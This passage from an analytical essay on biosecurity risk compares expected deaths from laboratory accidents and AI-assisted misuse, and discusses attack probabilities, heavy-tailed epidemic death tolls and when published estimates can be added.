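In the example with 1,000 and 900 deaths, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the attacker is adaptive and always takes the worst option left, and a 40 per cent chance that he picks at random and gives up if blocked. Expected deaths are then 980 with no new defence, 720 with the block and 784 with the broader measure. The block is the better policy unless the chance of an adaptive attacker is above about 76 per cent, so the government only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that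 figure.

### Three claims about the attack probability

Critics of attack probabilities may mean that no such probability exists, that it exists but is poorly known, or that it holds only while policy stays the same.

The claim that no probability exists is the hardest to defend. Insurers set prices for burglary and even terrorism cover, though both crimes depend on people's choices. If a probability is a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick held, a free choice can have one. Even the National Research Council committee wrote that probability theory was suited to the task and that no alternative was needed. The self-defeating ranking shows only that some estimates cannot be both published and correct. An analyst who knew the attacker's rule and kept the ranking secret could predict his choice with certainty.

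There is much better evidence that the probability is poorly known. During the review of gain-of-function research, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* that the government could not analyse the security risks of research without first determining how likely bioweapons were to threaten the country. They called such an assessment "fraught with uncertainty". They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers, and the experts still disagreed widely about the threat. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement, and expected deaths from misuse change in direct proportion to the probability the analyst uses.

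More alarming forecasts have been hard to check. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (D'Agostino and Martin, 2009) reports that in December 2008 a US commission judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, and that they were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. No biological attack with mass casualties followed. But the commission's forecast applied only if the world failed to act "decisively and with great urgency", and nobody can say whether governments acted that way.

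The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this vagueness by asking for separate forecasts with and without named safeguards. Its forecasters could consider whether attackers would find a way around each safeguard, but their percentages do not show how many forecasters did so. An analyst who adjusts the figures for attackers' adaptation may therefore count it twice.

There is no historical record to consult for the most extreme attacks. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) cite a 2008 conference survey in which the median estimate was a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. They use it as a rough starting point and warn that the answers were probably subjective and unreliable.

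None of this justifies setting the probability of an attack at zero. Inglesby and Relman (2016), in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately to cause widespread harm?*, argued that the absence of biological attacks in recent history was not a sufficient reason to dismiss the danger, and that it should be taken more seriously in the gain-of-function debate. Manheim and Lewis do list the anthrax letters and alleged military use in Rhodesia in the late 1970s, but the record contains no epidemic that anyone is known to have started on purpose.

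A short calculation supports Inglesby and Relman. If the chance of an epidemic from an attack were 0.15 per cent a year, Righetti's baseline for lone attackers, there would be a 93 per cent chance of seeing none in 50 years. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be 47 per cent. Fifty years without such an epidemic is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small rather than much larger, and it is weaker still if new technology has changed the rate.

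Both sides more or less accept that an attack probability is valid only for a fixed policy. Ezell and von Winterfeldt say that analysts must reassess the probabilities when defences change, and Brown and Cox show what can happen if they don't. An analyst cannot estimate a new safeguard's effect simply by lowering one number in Righetti's chain, because attackers who are stopped may try something else. If they turn to guns or explosives, biological deaths fall by more than total deaths do.

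A misuse entry in a ledger should therefore include its date and the defences it assumes. An analyst comparing two policies needs a separate entry for each, with an estimate of what attackers would do under that policy.

### Do accident rates respond to policy too?

Brown and Cox write that no comparable limitation applies to natural hazards or engineered systems. That is true of earthquakes but less clearly true of laboratories, because their staff also respond to rules and incentives. There is little direct evidence of how strongly they respond, so the numbers that follow are invented.

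Safer equipment may lead people to take less care or do more work. If 100 laboratories have 0.2 infections a year between them, and new cabinets halve the risk of each experiment, infections should fall to 0.1 a year. But if the laboratories feel safe enough to run 50% more experiments, infections fall only to 0.15, which is half the expected reduction. Brown and Cox describe a similar effect in terrorism insurance, where a US law protects infrastructure owners against losses from attacks and so gives them less reason to make their infrastructure resilient. A laboratory would not pay for most of the damage from a pandemic either, so its own costs are a poor guide to how careful it should be.

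Reporting rules can change the recorded rate without changing the real one. If laboratories have ten infections and report half of them, the register shows five. If a new policy cut infections to eight and raised reporting to three-quarters, the register would show six, so a successful reform would look like a failure. Punishing laboratories for the infections they report could lower the recorded number while the real number stayed the same or rose.

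Laboratories racing to publish may also cut corners, and a country that pauses a type of research may find that rivals abroad take it up. If a pause stops ten laboratory-years of work at home and five of them move to a country with twice the infection rate, it prevents no infections overall. The number of lives saved by a pause, like the value of blocking an attack, depends on how people respond.

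Accident rates, like attack probabilities, are valid only for a given policy, but the problem is usually smaller for accidents because even careless workers are not trying to defeat the safeguards. Where laboratories report reliably, a rising infection rate should also show up in the records after enough years of work, whereas an attacker's change of plan may leave no record until the attack.

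## Whether accidents and attacks would kill on the same scale

Estimating expected deaths from accidents and attacks requires both the chance that each would start an epidemic and the number of people that epidemic would kill. People often claim that accidents are frequent and mild while attacks are rare and severe. GovAI, for instance, calls some forms of misuse "rarer but often more severe" than laboratory accidents.

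The claim that accidents and attacks would kill on the same scale could refer to severity per incident or severity per epidemic. Severity per incident is the average number of deaths from an accident or attack, including those that come to nothing, while severity per epidemic averages only over those that lead to widespread disease. The formulas for expected deaths already include a take-off probability, so the per-epidemic figure is the correct input. Using the per-incident average would discount for harmless incidents twice.

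### Deaths per incident

Most incidents of either kind kill nobody. Merler and colleagues write that the CDC received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven described infections, and nobody died. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which killed one person, and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, which killed five, all through the anthrax letters. These figures suggest that accidents are frequent, with about 90 reports a year in the United States alone, but not that attacks are usually severe.

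Attacks by states have been deadlier. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one of them started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. No outbreak of undisputed laboratory origin is known to have killed nearly as many.

The record probably leaves out the mildest and the worst incidents, as Williams, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a chapter in a World Bank book on pandemics. Silent infections usually go unnoticed, though in 2022 Dutch wastewater monitoring happened to detect poliovirus from a laboratory worker who had no symptoms. People responsible for a major outbreak have strong reasons to hide their role, and false accusations are easy to make.

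The death toll from accidents depends heavily on how COVID-19 is counted. The disease killed about 20 million people in three years, by the estimate of excess deaths that Righetti uses. An analyst who gave a laboratory origin a 10 per cent chance, and counted that share of the deaths, would add 2 million to the accident record, far more than all the undisputed accidents combined. In a 2024 study that Williams and colleagues cite, most experts thought a natural origin likely, but about a fifth gave other explanations a more than 50 per cent chance.

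The comparison also depends on what counts as an incident. About 1.7 per cent of the US release reports involved an infection. If every report had concerned an enhanced influenza virus, between 0.09 and 1 per cent of them would have led to a pandemic, based on Lipsitch and Inglesby's take-off range. Righetti gives a completed attack a 20 per cent chance of starting an epidemic. An attack would therefore look about 20 to 230 times as severe as an accident, even if the resulting epidemics killed equal numbers of people. But few would-be attackers complete an attack. Righetti's baseline figures imply about a 0.07 per cent chance of an epidemic for each person who begins an attack project, slightly below the range for accidents.

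### What intent could change once an epidemic begins

An attacker who wants mass death can choose the agent, whereas an accident involves whatever the laboratory was handling. This is a reason to expect attacks to be worse, but perhaps not by much. Righetti notes that attackers may pick the virus that is easiest to make instead of the deadliest, although people trying to kill are also less likely to end up with the mildest. Researchers who study enhanced pathogens also choose unusually transmissible or virulent strains, because they want to understand them, and an escaped strain could be worse than anything a lone attacker could make.

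An attacker may also cause more first infections than an accident would. That raises the chance of take-off and gives the epidemic a head start, but it has little effect on how many people eventually catch the disease. In the simplest standard model, where nobody is immune at first and nobody changes their behavior, the share of the population infected by the end, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

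where R is the reproduction number. If R is 1.5, z is about 58 per cent, whether the epidemic began with one infection or ten, and whether or not anyone intended it. Real influenza pandemics have infected fewer people than the model predicts, partly because people do change their behavior. If cases double every three days, starting with ten infections instead of one puts the epidemic about ten days ahead. Ten days could matter for closing schools or tracing contacts, but it is short compared with the months it takes to produce a new vaccine.

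Disclosure is a better reason to expect accidents to be milder than attacks. A laboratory that reports an escape can tell doctors what they are dealing with and may have samples or even a vaccine to share, while an attacker can keep all this secret. But some terrorists want publicity for their attacks, and laboratories don't always want an escape known. An accident that staff don't notice, or that their government denies, as happened after Sverdlovsk, gives health agencies no more warning than an attack would.

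### Two death tolls for different events

The published estimates seem to reverse the common claim that attacks would kill more people than accidents. The low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for accidents is 20 million deaths, twice the top of Righetti's range for attacks. Lipsitch and Inglesby raised that low end from 2 million in a 2015 erratum.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby (accident) | Righetti (misuse) |
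|---|---|---|
| Event | Worldwide influenza pandemic | Any epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths |
| Virus | Strain enhanced in a laboratory | Known virus |
| Basis for the death toll | Share of the world infected × share of them who die | Sizes of past epidemics |
| Deaths | 20 million to 1.6 billion, as corrected in 2015 (originally 2 million to 1.4 billion) | 0.1 million to 10 million, central value 2.5 million |

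The difference comes from the events they modeled. Lipsitch and Inglesby started with a dangerous new strain and assumed that it had already spread around the world. Righetti included epidemics that health agencies might stop after 10,000 deaths, and his range runs from the death toll of Ebola to slightly below that of COVID-19. Neither estimate is evidence that accidents are worse, because the higher range would apply to an attack if a thief stole and released the enhanced strain, and the lower range would apply to an accident if Righetti's known virus escaped from a laboratory.

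Other figures support this reading. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Gryphon Scientific estimated that a laboratory outbreak of unenhanced influenza would kill 4 million to 80 million people, which overlaps with Righetti's range for attacks. Righetti's sources also include a figure of about 20 million deaths for an average influenza pandemic, which matches the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's corrected range. He set it aside when he summarised his sources, most of which gave averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths for epidemics in general.

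Righetti's central value of 2.5 million deaths also implies a much milder disease than Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, or a contained epidemic. If a pandemic infected a third of today's 8 billion people and killed 2.5 million, about 0.1 per cent of the infected would die. The lowest fatality rate in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculations was 1 per cent.

Past pandemics give some support to both ranges. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, scaled the death tolls of past epidemics to the present world population. On their figures, a repeat of each of four influenza pandemics would now kill 4.6 million people (1889), 5.2 million (1957), 2.1 million (1968) and 0.4 million (2009), all within Righetti's range. A repeat of 1918 would kill 194 million, which is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and about 20 times the top of Righetti's. The mean of the five is 41 million,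 but without 1918 it is 3 million.

Each death toll also has to be paired with a matching take-off probability. Multiplying Righetti's 20 per cent by a toll of 1.6 billion would treat every epidemic that reached 10,000 deaths as a worldwide catastrophe.

### Why the mean is unstable

Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. By their figures, the Black Death accounts for 39 per cent of all the deaths on the list, and the four largest epidemics for 82 per cent. Without the Black Death, the mean falls to 3 million.

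They concluded that the largest tolls follow a power law, in which the probability of more than x deaths is proportional to

x^(−α)

Their estimate of α was about 0.62. With that value, a toll ten times larger is only about a quarter as likely, so epidemics in each tenfold band of size contribute about 2.4 times as much to the mean as those in the band below. If tolls had no upper limit, the mean would be infinite, as it is whenever α is 1 or less. The average of any real record would still be finite, but it would jump each time a new largest epidemic occurred.

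Tolls do have an upper limit, because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore replaced each toll y with

z = L − H × ln((H − y) ÷ (H − L))

where H is the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020, and L is the smallest toll that counts. For tolls far below H the two numbers are almost the same: the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. As y approaches H, z grows without limit, so a power law can apply to z without predicting impossible tolls. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the power law to z and converted the result back into deaths. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the mean rose to 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million for the same epidemics in the record. For all epidemics on the list, it rose from 4.9 million to 7 million.

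The limit makes the mean finite but not reliable. With a tail this heavy, well over half of the mean comes from epidemics that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Only the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian killed that large a share, according to Cirillo and Taleb's figures.

The main critic, Corral (2020), reanalysed the same data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and found that a log-normal distribution fitted equally well. This distribution, in which the logarithms of the tolls form a bell curve, is also heavy-tailed, but its mean is finite even without a population limit. One of Cirillo and Taleb's tests divides the largest toll by the total so far, a ratio that should shrink towards zero as the record grows if the mean is finite. It did not shrink to zero for the 72 epidemics. But the ratio also stayed well above zero when Corral generated artificial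 records of the same length from a log-normal distribution, so 72 epidemics are too few for the test to distinguish the two distributions.

Corral also found that the estimate of α rose as he limited the data to deadlier epidemics. It was 0.34 for tolls above about 33,000, 0.45 above about 360,000, and more than 1 for the very largest. A true power law with α below 1 would not generally show such a steady rise. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledged that their own margin of error is wide enough to allow a finite mean.

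The two sides also disagree about missing data. Cirillo and Taleb randomly altered every toll by up to 20 per cent and, in a separate test, removed up to seven epidemics. α stayed below 1 each time. Corral replied that removing epidemics cannot make up for those that were never on the list. The list has only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, and he named ten large Spanish epidemics that it omits.

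To show how much the choice of distribution matters, Corral calculated the expected final death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 such epidemics on the list killed an average of 21 million. The log-normal distribution gives an expected toll of 109 million, and the power law without a population limit gives an infinite one. The log-normal figure also ignores the population limit, and on Corral's fitted values, roughly half of it comes from epidemics that would kill more than 8 billion people. Corral warned that any correction for this depends on how the analyst imposes the limit.

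Corral is right that the data do not establish a power law, but that is little reassurance about the mean death toll. He wrote that the risks from a log-normal tail can be enormous, and he gave a theoretical reason why a power law might be correct. If societies respond to large epidemics just strongly enough to hold the reproduction number near one, a simple model of contagion predicts a power law with α equal to 0.5.

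A larger dataset also points to a heavy tail. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measured deaths per year as a share of the world population. They found a power law with α of about 0.71. At the recent rate of new epidemics, they expected one as intense as the 1918 influenza about every 877 years, and one like COVID-19 about every 129 years. They left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so their tail may be too heavy for a world with modern medicine.

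These records cover mostly natural epidemics, and human-caused ones may differ. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the historical data imply. He suggested that a virus capable of killing that many people might be much harder to design on purpose. If so, attacks by individuals would be less likely to cause extreme death tolls, but the difficulty of design matters less for a laboratory whose staff have already made a dangerous strain.

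Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead applied a power law to attacks themselves, taking an α of about 0.5 from past research on chemical and biological terrorism. If every attack killed at least one person, half of all attacks would kill four or fewer, yet the mean would be more than 80,000, even with deaths capped at the world population. A typical attack can therefore kill few people even when the average is very high, but this calculation is weak evidence about the real average. Most recorded attacks killed nobody, and the past research counted injuries as well as deaths. Few of the attacks used a contagious agent, so they are no guide to how large an epidemic would become.

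### Entering severity in the ledger

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, argued that decisions about pandemic risk should not rest on an expected average or a point estimate. His argument directly challenges the use of an expected-death figure. Taleb allowed an exception when there is a real reason to treat a case differently from the general record. A laboratory that works with one well-studied virus may qualify, because doctors know roughly how many patients the virus kills. The category "AI-designed pathogens" does not qualify, because it includes viruses that nobody has made yet.

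The world's population is finite, so a mean exists for every entry. An analyst can therefore still calculate expected deaths, but cannot treat the result as stable. Suppose that one epidemic in 100 would kill a billion people. Adding that outcome to Righetti's central toll of 2.5 million raises the mean to about 12.5 million, and expected deaths from lone attackers at his baseline rise fivefold. Adding it to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest corrected toll, 20 million, raises the mean to about 30 million, and expected deaths from a laboratory-year rise by half. The misuse entry is more sensitive to such rare outcomes because its typical toll is smaller.

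Righetti's sources show a similar effect with real data. When he excluded epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, their averages fell from between 1 million and 4.5 million to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. An entry that gives the mean with and without such epidemics lets readers see how much it depends on events of almost unprecedented size. It also helps to list the chance of exceeding a few fixed tolls, such as 100,000 and 100 million, because that chance changes less than the mean when someone revises the far end of the tail.

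The type of disease affects the death toll at least as much as whether the release was deliberate. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated future epidemics and estimated an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, but only 26,000 from viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Part of that hundredfold difference reflects how often each kind of epidemic occurs. Even so, an analyst should start with the same range of death tolls for accidental and deliberate release of the same pathogen, and change the range for one of them only for a stated reason, such as slower detection.

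## When the two estimates can be added

An analyst with one expected-death figure for accidents and another for attacks can add them without knowing how accidents and attacks affect each other. If A is the number of deaths from accidents in a given year and M is the number from misuse, then

E[A + M] = E[A] + E[M]

where E means the expected value, or mean. The rule is exact. People go wrong with it mainly by adding figures that are not means, or that describe different periods, places or states of technology.

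### Why correlation does not matter

Imagine a list of every way the year could turn out. Each entry on the list has a number of accident deaths, a, a number of misuse deaths, m, and a probability, p. The expected total is the sum of (a + m) × p over the whole list. Multiplying out the brackets gives

sum of (a × p) + sum of (m × p)

and these two sums are the expected deaths from accidents and from misuse. The algebra is the same whether accidents make attacks more likely, less likely or neither.

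Accidents and attacks probably affect each other. An AI system that makes laboratory work easier could lead to more of both. A serious accident might give someone the idea for an attack, or lead a government to tighten controls that also stop attackers. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance of an attack that kills 1,000. The last column of the table gives the 95th percentile, the number that annual deaths do not exceed in 95 per cent of years.

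| How the two are linked | Neither happens | One happens | Both happen | Expected deaths | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 200 | 1,000 |
| Always in the same year | 90% | 0% | 10% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Never in the same year | 80% | 20% | 0% | 200 | 1,000 |

Expected deaths are 200 in every row, but the link still matters to anyone planning hospital capacity, because the chance of a year with 2,000 deaths ranges from zero to 10 per cent.

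The misuse figure has to be an average over all years, including those with an accident. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, independently of each other. Suppose also that an attack kills 1,000 people in a year without an accident, but 3,000 in a year with one, because hospitals are already busy. An attack then kills 1,200 people on average, and expected misuse deaths are 120 a year. An analyst who considered only years without an accident would enter 100, and the total would be 20 too low. The error could also go the other way, since precautions against one epidemic may slow another.

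Correlation causes more trouble when analysts multiply, as Lipsitch and Inglesby do, and as Righetti does, to get their estimates. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful, with an infection rate of 0.1 per cent a year and a 5 per cent chance that an infection starts an epidemic. The other half are careless, with an infection rate of 0.3 per cent and a 35 per cent chance that an infection starts an epidemic, because they are slow to notice infections. Multiplying the averages, 0.2 per cent and 20 per cent, gives a 0.04 per cent chance of an epidemic per laboratory-year. The true average is 0.055 per cent, more than a third higher, because most infections happen in the careless laboratories, where each one is also more likely to start an epidemic.

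Righetti warned his reviewers about a similar error, the "multiple-stage fallacy" of treating linked steps as if they were independent. If the estimate for either pathway contains such an error, adding the two estimates does not correct it.

### What the figures must have in common

The figures must cover the same period. The accident figure is per laboratory-year, while Righetti's figures are for the whole world in one calendar year. To convert the accident figure, an analyst must multiply it by the number of laboratories doing the work, and nobody has a full count. Klotz's 14 facilities are a minimum. One comment in NIH's *Combined Public Comments* argued that there were probably many such laboratories worldwide, many without NIH funding, so a count based on the agency's grants would be too low.

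The two estimates must also use the same population and baseline. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a world population of 7 billion. Using 8 billion raises the low end of their range from 2,000 to about 2,300 expected deaths per laboratory-year, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. It matters more that both estimates are based on the same AI systems and safeguards. Righetti's AI scenario has no new safeguards, so it should not be added to an accident estimate for a world with strict new laboratory controls.

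The two estimates must also rest on consistent assumptions. Fouchier doubted that viruses adapted to ferrets would spread well among people. An analyst who accepts this when estimating accidents should also apply it to an attacker who copies the same viruses. Righetti's take-off probability for attacks includes only a 40 per cent chance that any known design could cause an epidemic. If none could, those designs could not start one by accident either. This shared doubt makes the total more uncertain than if the two pathways were unrelated, but the means can still be added.

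Subtracting one estimate from another has the same requirements as adding them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, twice Righetti's 0.15 per cent for lone attackers. Righetti speculated that laboratory accidents explain part of the gap. Someone might therefore treat the remaining 0.15 per cent as the experts' estimate for accidents. Divided among Klotz's 14 facilities, that would be about 0.011 per cent per laboratory-year, very close to the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

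This apparent agreement is not evidence for either figure. The 0.3 and 0.15 per cent estimates come from different people, who may not have agreed about attacks, and the estimates cover different attackers and different sizes of epidemic.

Both means must be finite. The world's limited population guarantees this, although a heavy tail can make the means unstable. The two estimates also must not count the same event. If someone added the estimate of theft that Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for to their accident figure, that figure would include some misuse even before the misuse estimate was added.

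*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav and colleagues, gives averages of 2.5 million deaths a year worldwide from respiratory pandemics and 26,000 from viral haemorrhagic fevers. These can be added because both are means for the same area and period, and the two groups of diseases do not overlap. The total is about 2.53 million deaths a year.

### What does not add

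Adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total. Suppose two independent sources each have a 40 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people in a year. Each has a median of zero deaths, because in most years it kills nobody. But there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one kills 1,000 people, so the median for their combined deaths is 1,000.

Percentiles have the same problem. In the invented country with an accident and an attack, the 95th percentile for each event alone is 1,000 deaths. Adding the two gives 2,000, which is the correct 95th percentile for the total only if the events always happen in the same year. Adding the upper ends of two ranges therefore tends to exaggerate the death toll in a bad year, unless accidents and attacks tend to happen in the same years.

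An analyst who wants a range for the total can simulate both pathways together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method. Experts first estimate the danger with negligible use of AI, then how much AI changes each factor. A computer then runs many thousands of simulations, each combining random values for the factors drawn from distributions that represent the experts' uncertainty. To cover accidents and attacks, each simulation would add the deaths from both. Anything that affects both, such as how well vaccines work, should have the same value for both pathways within a simulation. The average total will equal the sum of the two means, and the analyst can read percentiles directly from the list of totals.

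Chances of at least one event do not quite add either:

P(accident or attack) = P(accident) + P(attack) − P(both)

For rare events in a single year, the last term hardly matters. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, Klotz's 14 facilities would together have about a 1.4 per cent chance of starting a pandemic in a year. Righetti's estimate for lone attackers with AI is 1.05 per cent. The sum is 2.45 per cent, which is only about 0.015 percentage points too high if the two are independent. But over 50 years, adding the yearly chances gives an impossible 122 per cent, while the correct figure is about 71 per cent. The sum is actually the expected number of epidemics, about 1.2 in 50 years, which can be added in the same way as expected deaths.

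The effects of separate changes may not add if the changes interact. For the science graduates in Righetti's model, AI increases both the share who are capable and the share who are willing. His central values give these yearly chances of an attack:

| | Willingness without AI | Willingness with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability without AI** | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| **Capability with AI** | 2.2% | 4.4% |

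Greater capability alone adds 2 percentage points and greater willingness alone adds 0.2, but together they add 4.2. For the same reason, adding the separate effects of safeguards can overstate their combined benefit. Starting from 4.4 per cent, a safeguard that cancelled the gain in capability would remove 4 points, and one that cancelled the gain in willingness would remove 2.2. Those effects sum to about 6 points, although AI added only 4.2.

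Other safeguards prevent more harm together than the sum of what each would prevent alone. If attackers can easily switch between two suppliers, checking customers at only one may achieve little, while checking at both could stop many attacks. Experts Righetti interviewed compared the present barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Removing one matters less if the others are solid, but removing several can multiply the danger.

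When one safeguard reduces expected deaths from both accidental release and deliberate misuse, an analyst can calculate the two reductions separately and add them, provided that the safeguard is the only thing that changes. For example, a vaccine that halves deaths in every epidemic would prevent half the expected deaths from accidents and half of those from misuse.

### A ledger from published figures

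Because most of the apparent difference in severity between the published estimates comes from the events they describe, it helps to start with the same death toll for both. With Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the figures are:

- accidents: 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year × 2.5 million = 250 to 2,500 expected deaths per laboratory-year
- lone attackers: a rise from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent a year × 2.5 million = 22,500 additional expected deaths a year

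The attacks that AI adds in a year would therefore kill as many people, on average, as accidents in 9 to 90 laboratory-years of enhanced-influenza work. If all 14 of Klotz's facilities were active, their accidents would cause 3,500 to 35,000 expected deaths a year, so either accidents or AI-added attacks could cause more deaths. The comparison probably understates deaths from accidents, because Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a worldwide pandemic, while Righetti included any epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths.

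A shared toll removes the disagreement about severity but not the disagreement about how often accidents start pandemics:

| Source of the accident probability | Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Laboratory-years equal to 22,500 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US infection record and published take-off range | 250 to 2,500 | 9 to 90 |
| Klotz's calculation from the government's risk analysis | 0.45 | 50,000 |
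| Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory | less than 0.0001 | more than 200 million |

Leaving known influenza laboratories out of the total changes it noticeably if the analyst accepts the first row, but not if they accept either of the last two.

The result also depends on the unit of work. Lipsitch and Inglesby used their second infection record to estimate a 0.05 to 0.6 per cent chance of a pandemic per full-time worker-year. With the shared toll, that is 1,250 to 15,000 expected deaths per worker-year, so the AI increment equals only 1.5 to 18 worker-years. An analyst can use either of the two rates or average them, but should not add them.

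The comparison changes again when each estimate uses its own source's death toll. Lipsitch and Inglesby's corrected range is 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, and Righetti's published AI increment is 12,000 a year. That increment equals the expected deaths from six laboratory-years at the low end of the range, but less than those from three days of work in one laboratory at the high end. People who disagree about which pathway is worse may therefore be disagreeing about whether the next escaped virus would kill 1 or 60 per cent of the people it infects.

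### Righetti's medians

Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year appear to be medians, not means. His main summary chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the simulated results, and the text with a later chart gives the median as about 2,000. The arithmetic also supports this reading, because a 1.05 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average gives 26,250 expected deaths, well above 14,000. The same calculation at baseline gives 3,750, also above his figure.

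The toll of 2.5 million, by contrast, is close to a mean. Righetti calls it a "range mean" for 0.1 million to 10 million deaths. If 90 per cent of epidemics fell within that range and their tolls followed a lognormal distribution, the median toll would be 1 million and the mean about 2.7 million. Dividing the published deaths by the published chances gives 1.33 million deaths per epidemic in both scenarios, closer to the median than to the mean.

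An analyst can estimate the missing mean from Righetti's 90 per cent interval, which is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year with AI. In a lognormal distribution, that interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide on a logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation s is

s = (ln 305,000 − ln 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.68

and the mean is

median × e^(s² ÷ 2) ≈ 14,000 × 4.1 ≈ 58,000

The same steps give a mean of about 8,000 at baseline.

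| | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure (median) | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Estimated mean | 8,000 | 58,000 | 50,000 |

The means are rough, because Righetti's results do not fit a lognormal distribution exactly. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of his interval with AI is about 19,000 deaths, not 14,000. A lognormal curve through both ends of the interval would have a mean of about 79,000. The mean can also be estimated from the chance of an epidemic, for which Righetti gives a median of 1.05 per cent and a 90 per cent interval from 0.15 to 12.75 per cent. A lognormal fit gives a mean chance of about 2.6 per cent, and multiplying that by 2.5 million deaths gives about 65,000. The three estimates are close enough to show that the mean is probably several times the published figure, but calculating its exact value would require the simulation results.

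The difference is large enough to affect policy. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million and puts the harm that AI adds at about $100 billion a year. At the same value, 50,000 additional deaths would amount to about $440 billion in harm.

Under the lognormal fit, about four-fifths of the simulated results with AI would be below the mean, and the worst 5 per cent would account for about half of it. The median would hardly change if those worst results became ten times worse. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, warns that estimates that omit such extremes have a "massive blind spot" and lead governments to prepare too much for frequent, mild outbreaks. But the mean depends heavily on these extreme results, which are difficult to check.

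Righetti explained this problem in his instructions to reviewers. In one example, a lognormal distribution from 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a mean of 2.7 million, which falls to 1.7 million if the analyst rules out anything above 10 million. In another, an invented epidemic has a 50 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40 per cent chance of killing 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of killing 10 million. The instructions give the mean as 1.4 million, but these inputs give 1.05 million, about 96 per cent of which comes from the least likely outcome.

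Using means also changes the comparison that assumes the same death toll for an accident and an attack. The 0.9-percentage-point rise in the chance of an attack is the difference between two medians. Lognormal fits give a rise in the mean of about 2.3 points, or 57,000 expected deaths a year if the toll is 2.5 million. That equals the expected accident deaths from 23 to 230 laboratory-years, instead of 9 to 90.

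The accident entry must also be a mean, which cannbe calculated from the ends of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range alone. Treating 2,000 to 1.6 million as the 90 per cent interval of a lognormal distribution gives a mean of about 450,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Treating every value between those ends as equally likely on a logarithmic scale gives a mean of about 240,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed neither distribution, and the choice between them changes the accident entry by a factor of nearly two.

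### The missing number

Even with two means, an analyst could not yet write down the total that AI adds. That total is

(misuse deaths with AI − misuse deaths without AI) + (accident deaths with AI − accident deaths without AI)

Righetti's model estimates the part of the first bracket due to lone attackers. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure, once multiplied by the number of laboratories, belongs in the second bracket as part of accident deaths without AI. Nobody has published the corresponding figure with AI, so the subtraction can't be done.

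Ignoring this and adding the accident total for 14 laboratories to the 22,500 deaths from lone attackers would give 26,000 to 57,500 deaths a year, using the shared toll. That sum omits the 3,750 deaths a year that lone attackers would cause without AI, so it is not the full danger in a world with AI. It would equal the increase due to AI only if AI doubled the number of deaths from laboratory accidents.

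AI could instead reduce accident deaths. Suppose it doubled the amount of enhanced-influenza work but automation cut the infection rate per laboratory-year by two-thirds. The 14 laboratories would become 28, but together they would have only as many infections as about nine had before. Expected accident deaths would fall by about 1,200 to 11,700 a year, and the combined increment would be between about 11,000 and 21,000. On these invented assumptions, adding accidents would make the danger from AI look smaller than the misuse figure alone does.

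At the old infection rate and with the shared death toll, AI would have to lead to 9 to 90 extra laboratory-years of this work each year for accidents to add as many expected deaths as lone attackers. Starting from 14 laboratories, that is 1.6 to 7.4 times as much work as before. An increase near the bottom of that range is easy to imagine if AI makes experiments cheaper.

A ledger of what AI adds, with the shared toll of 2.5 million deaths, therefore looks like this:

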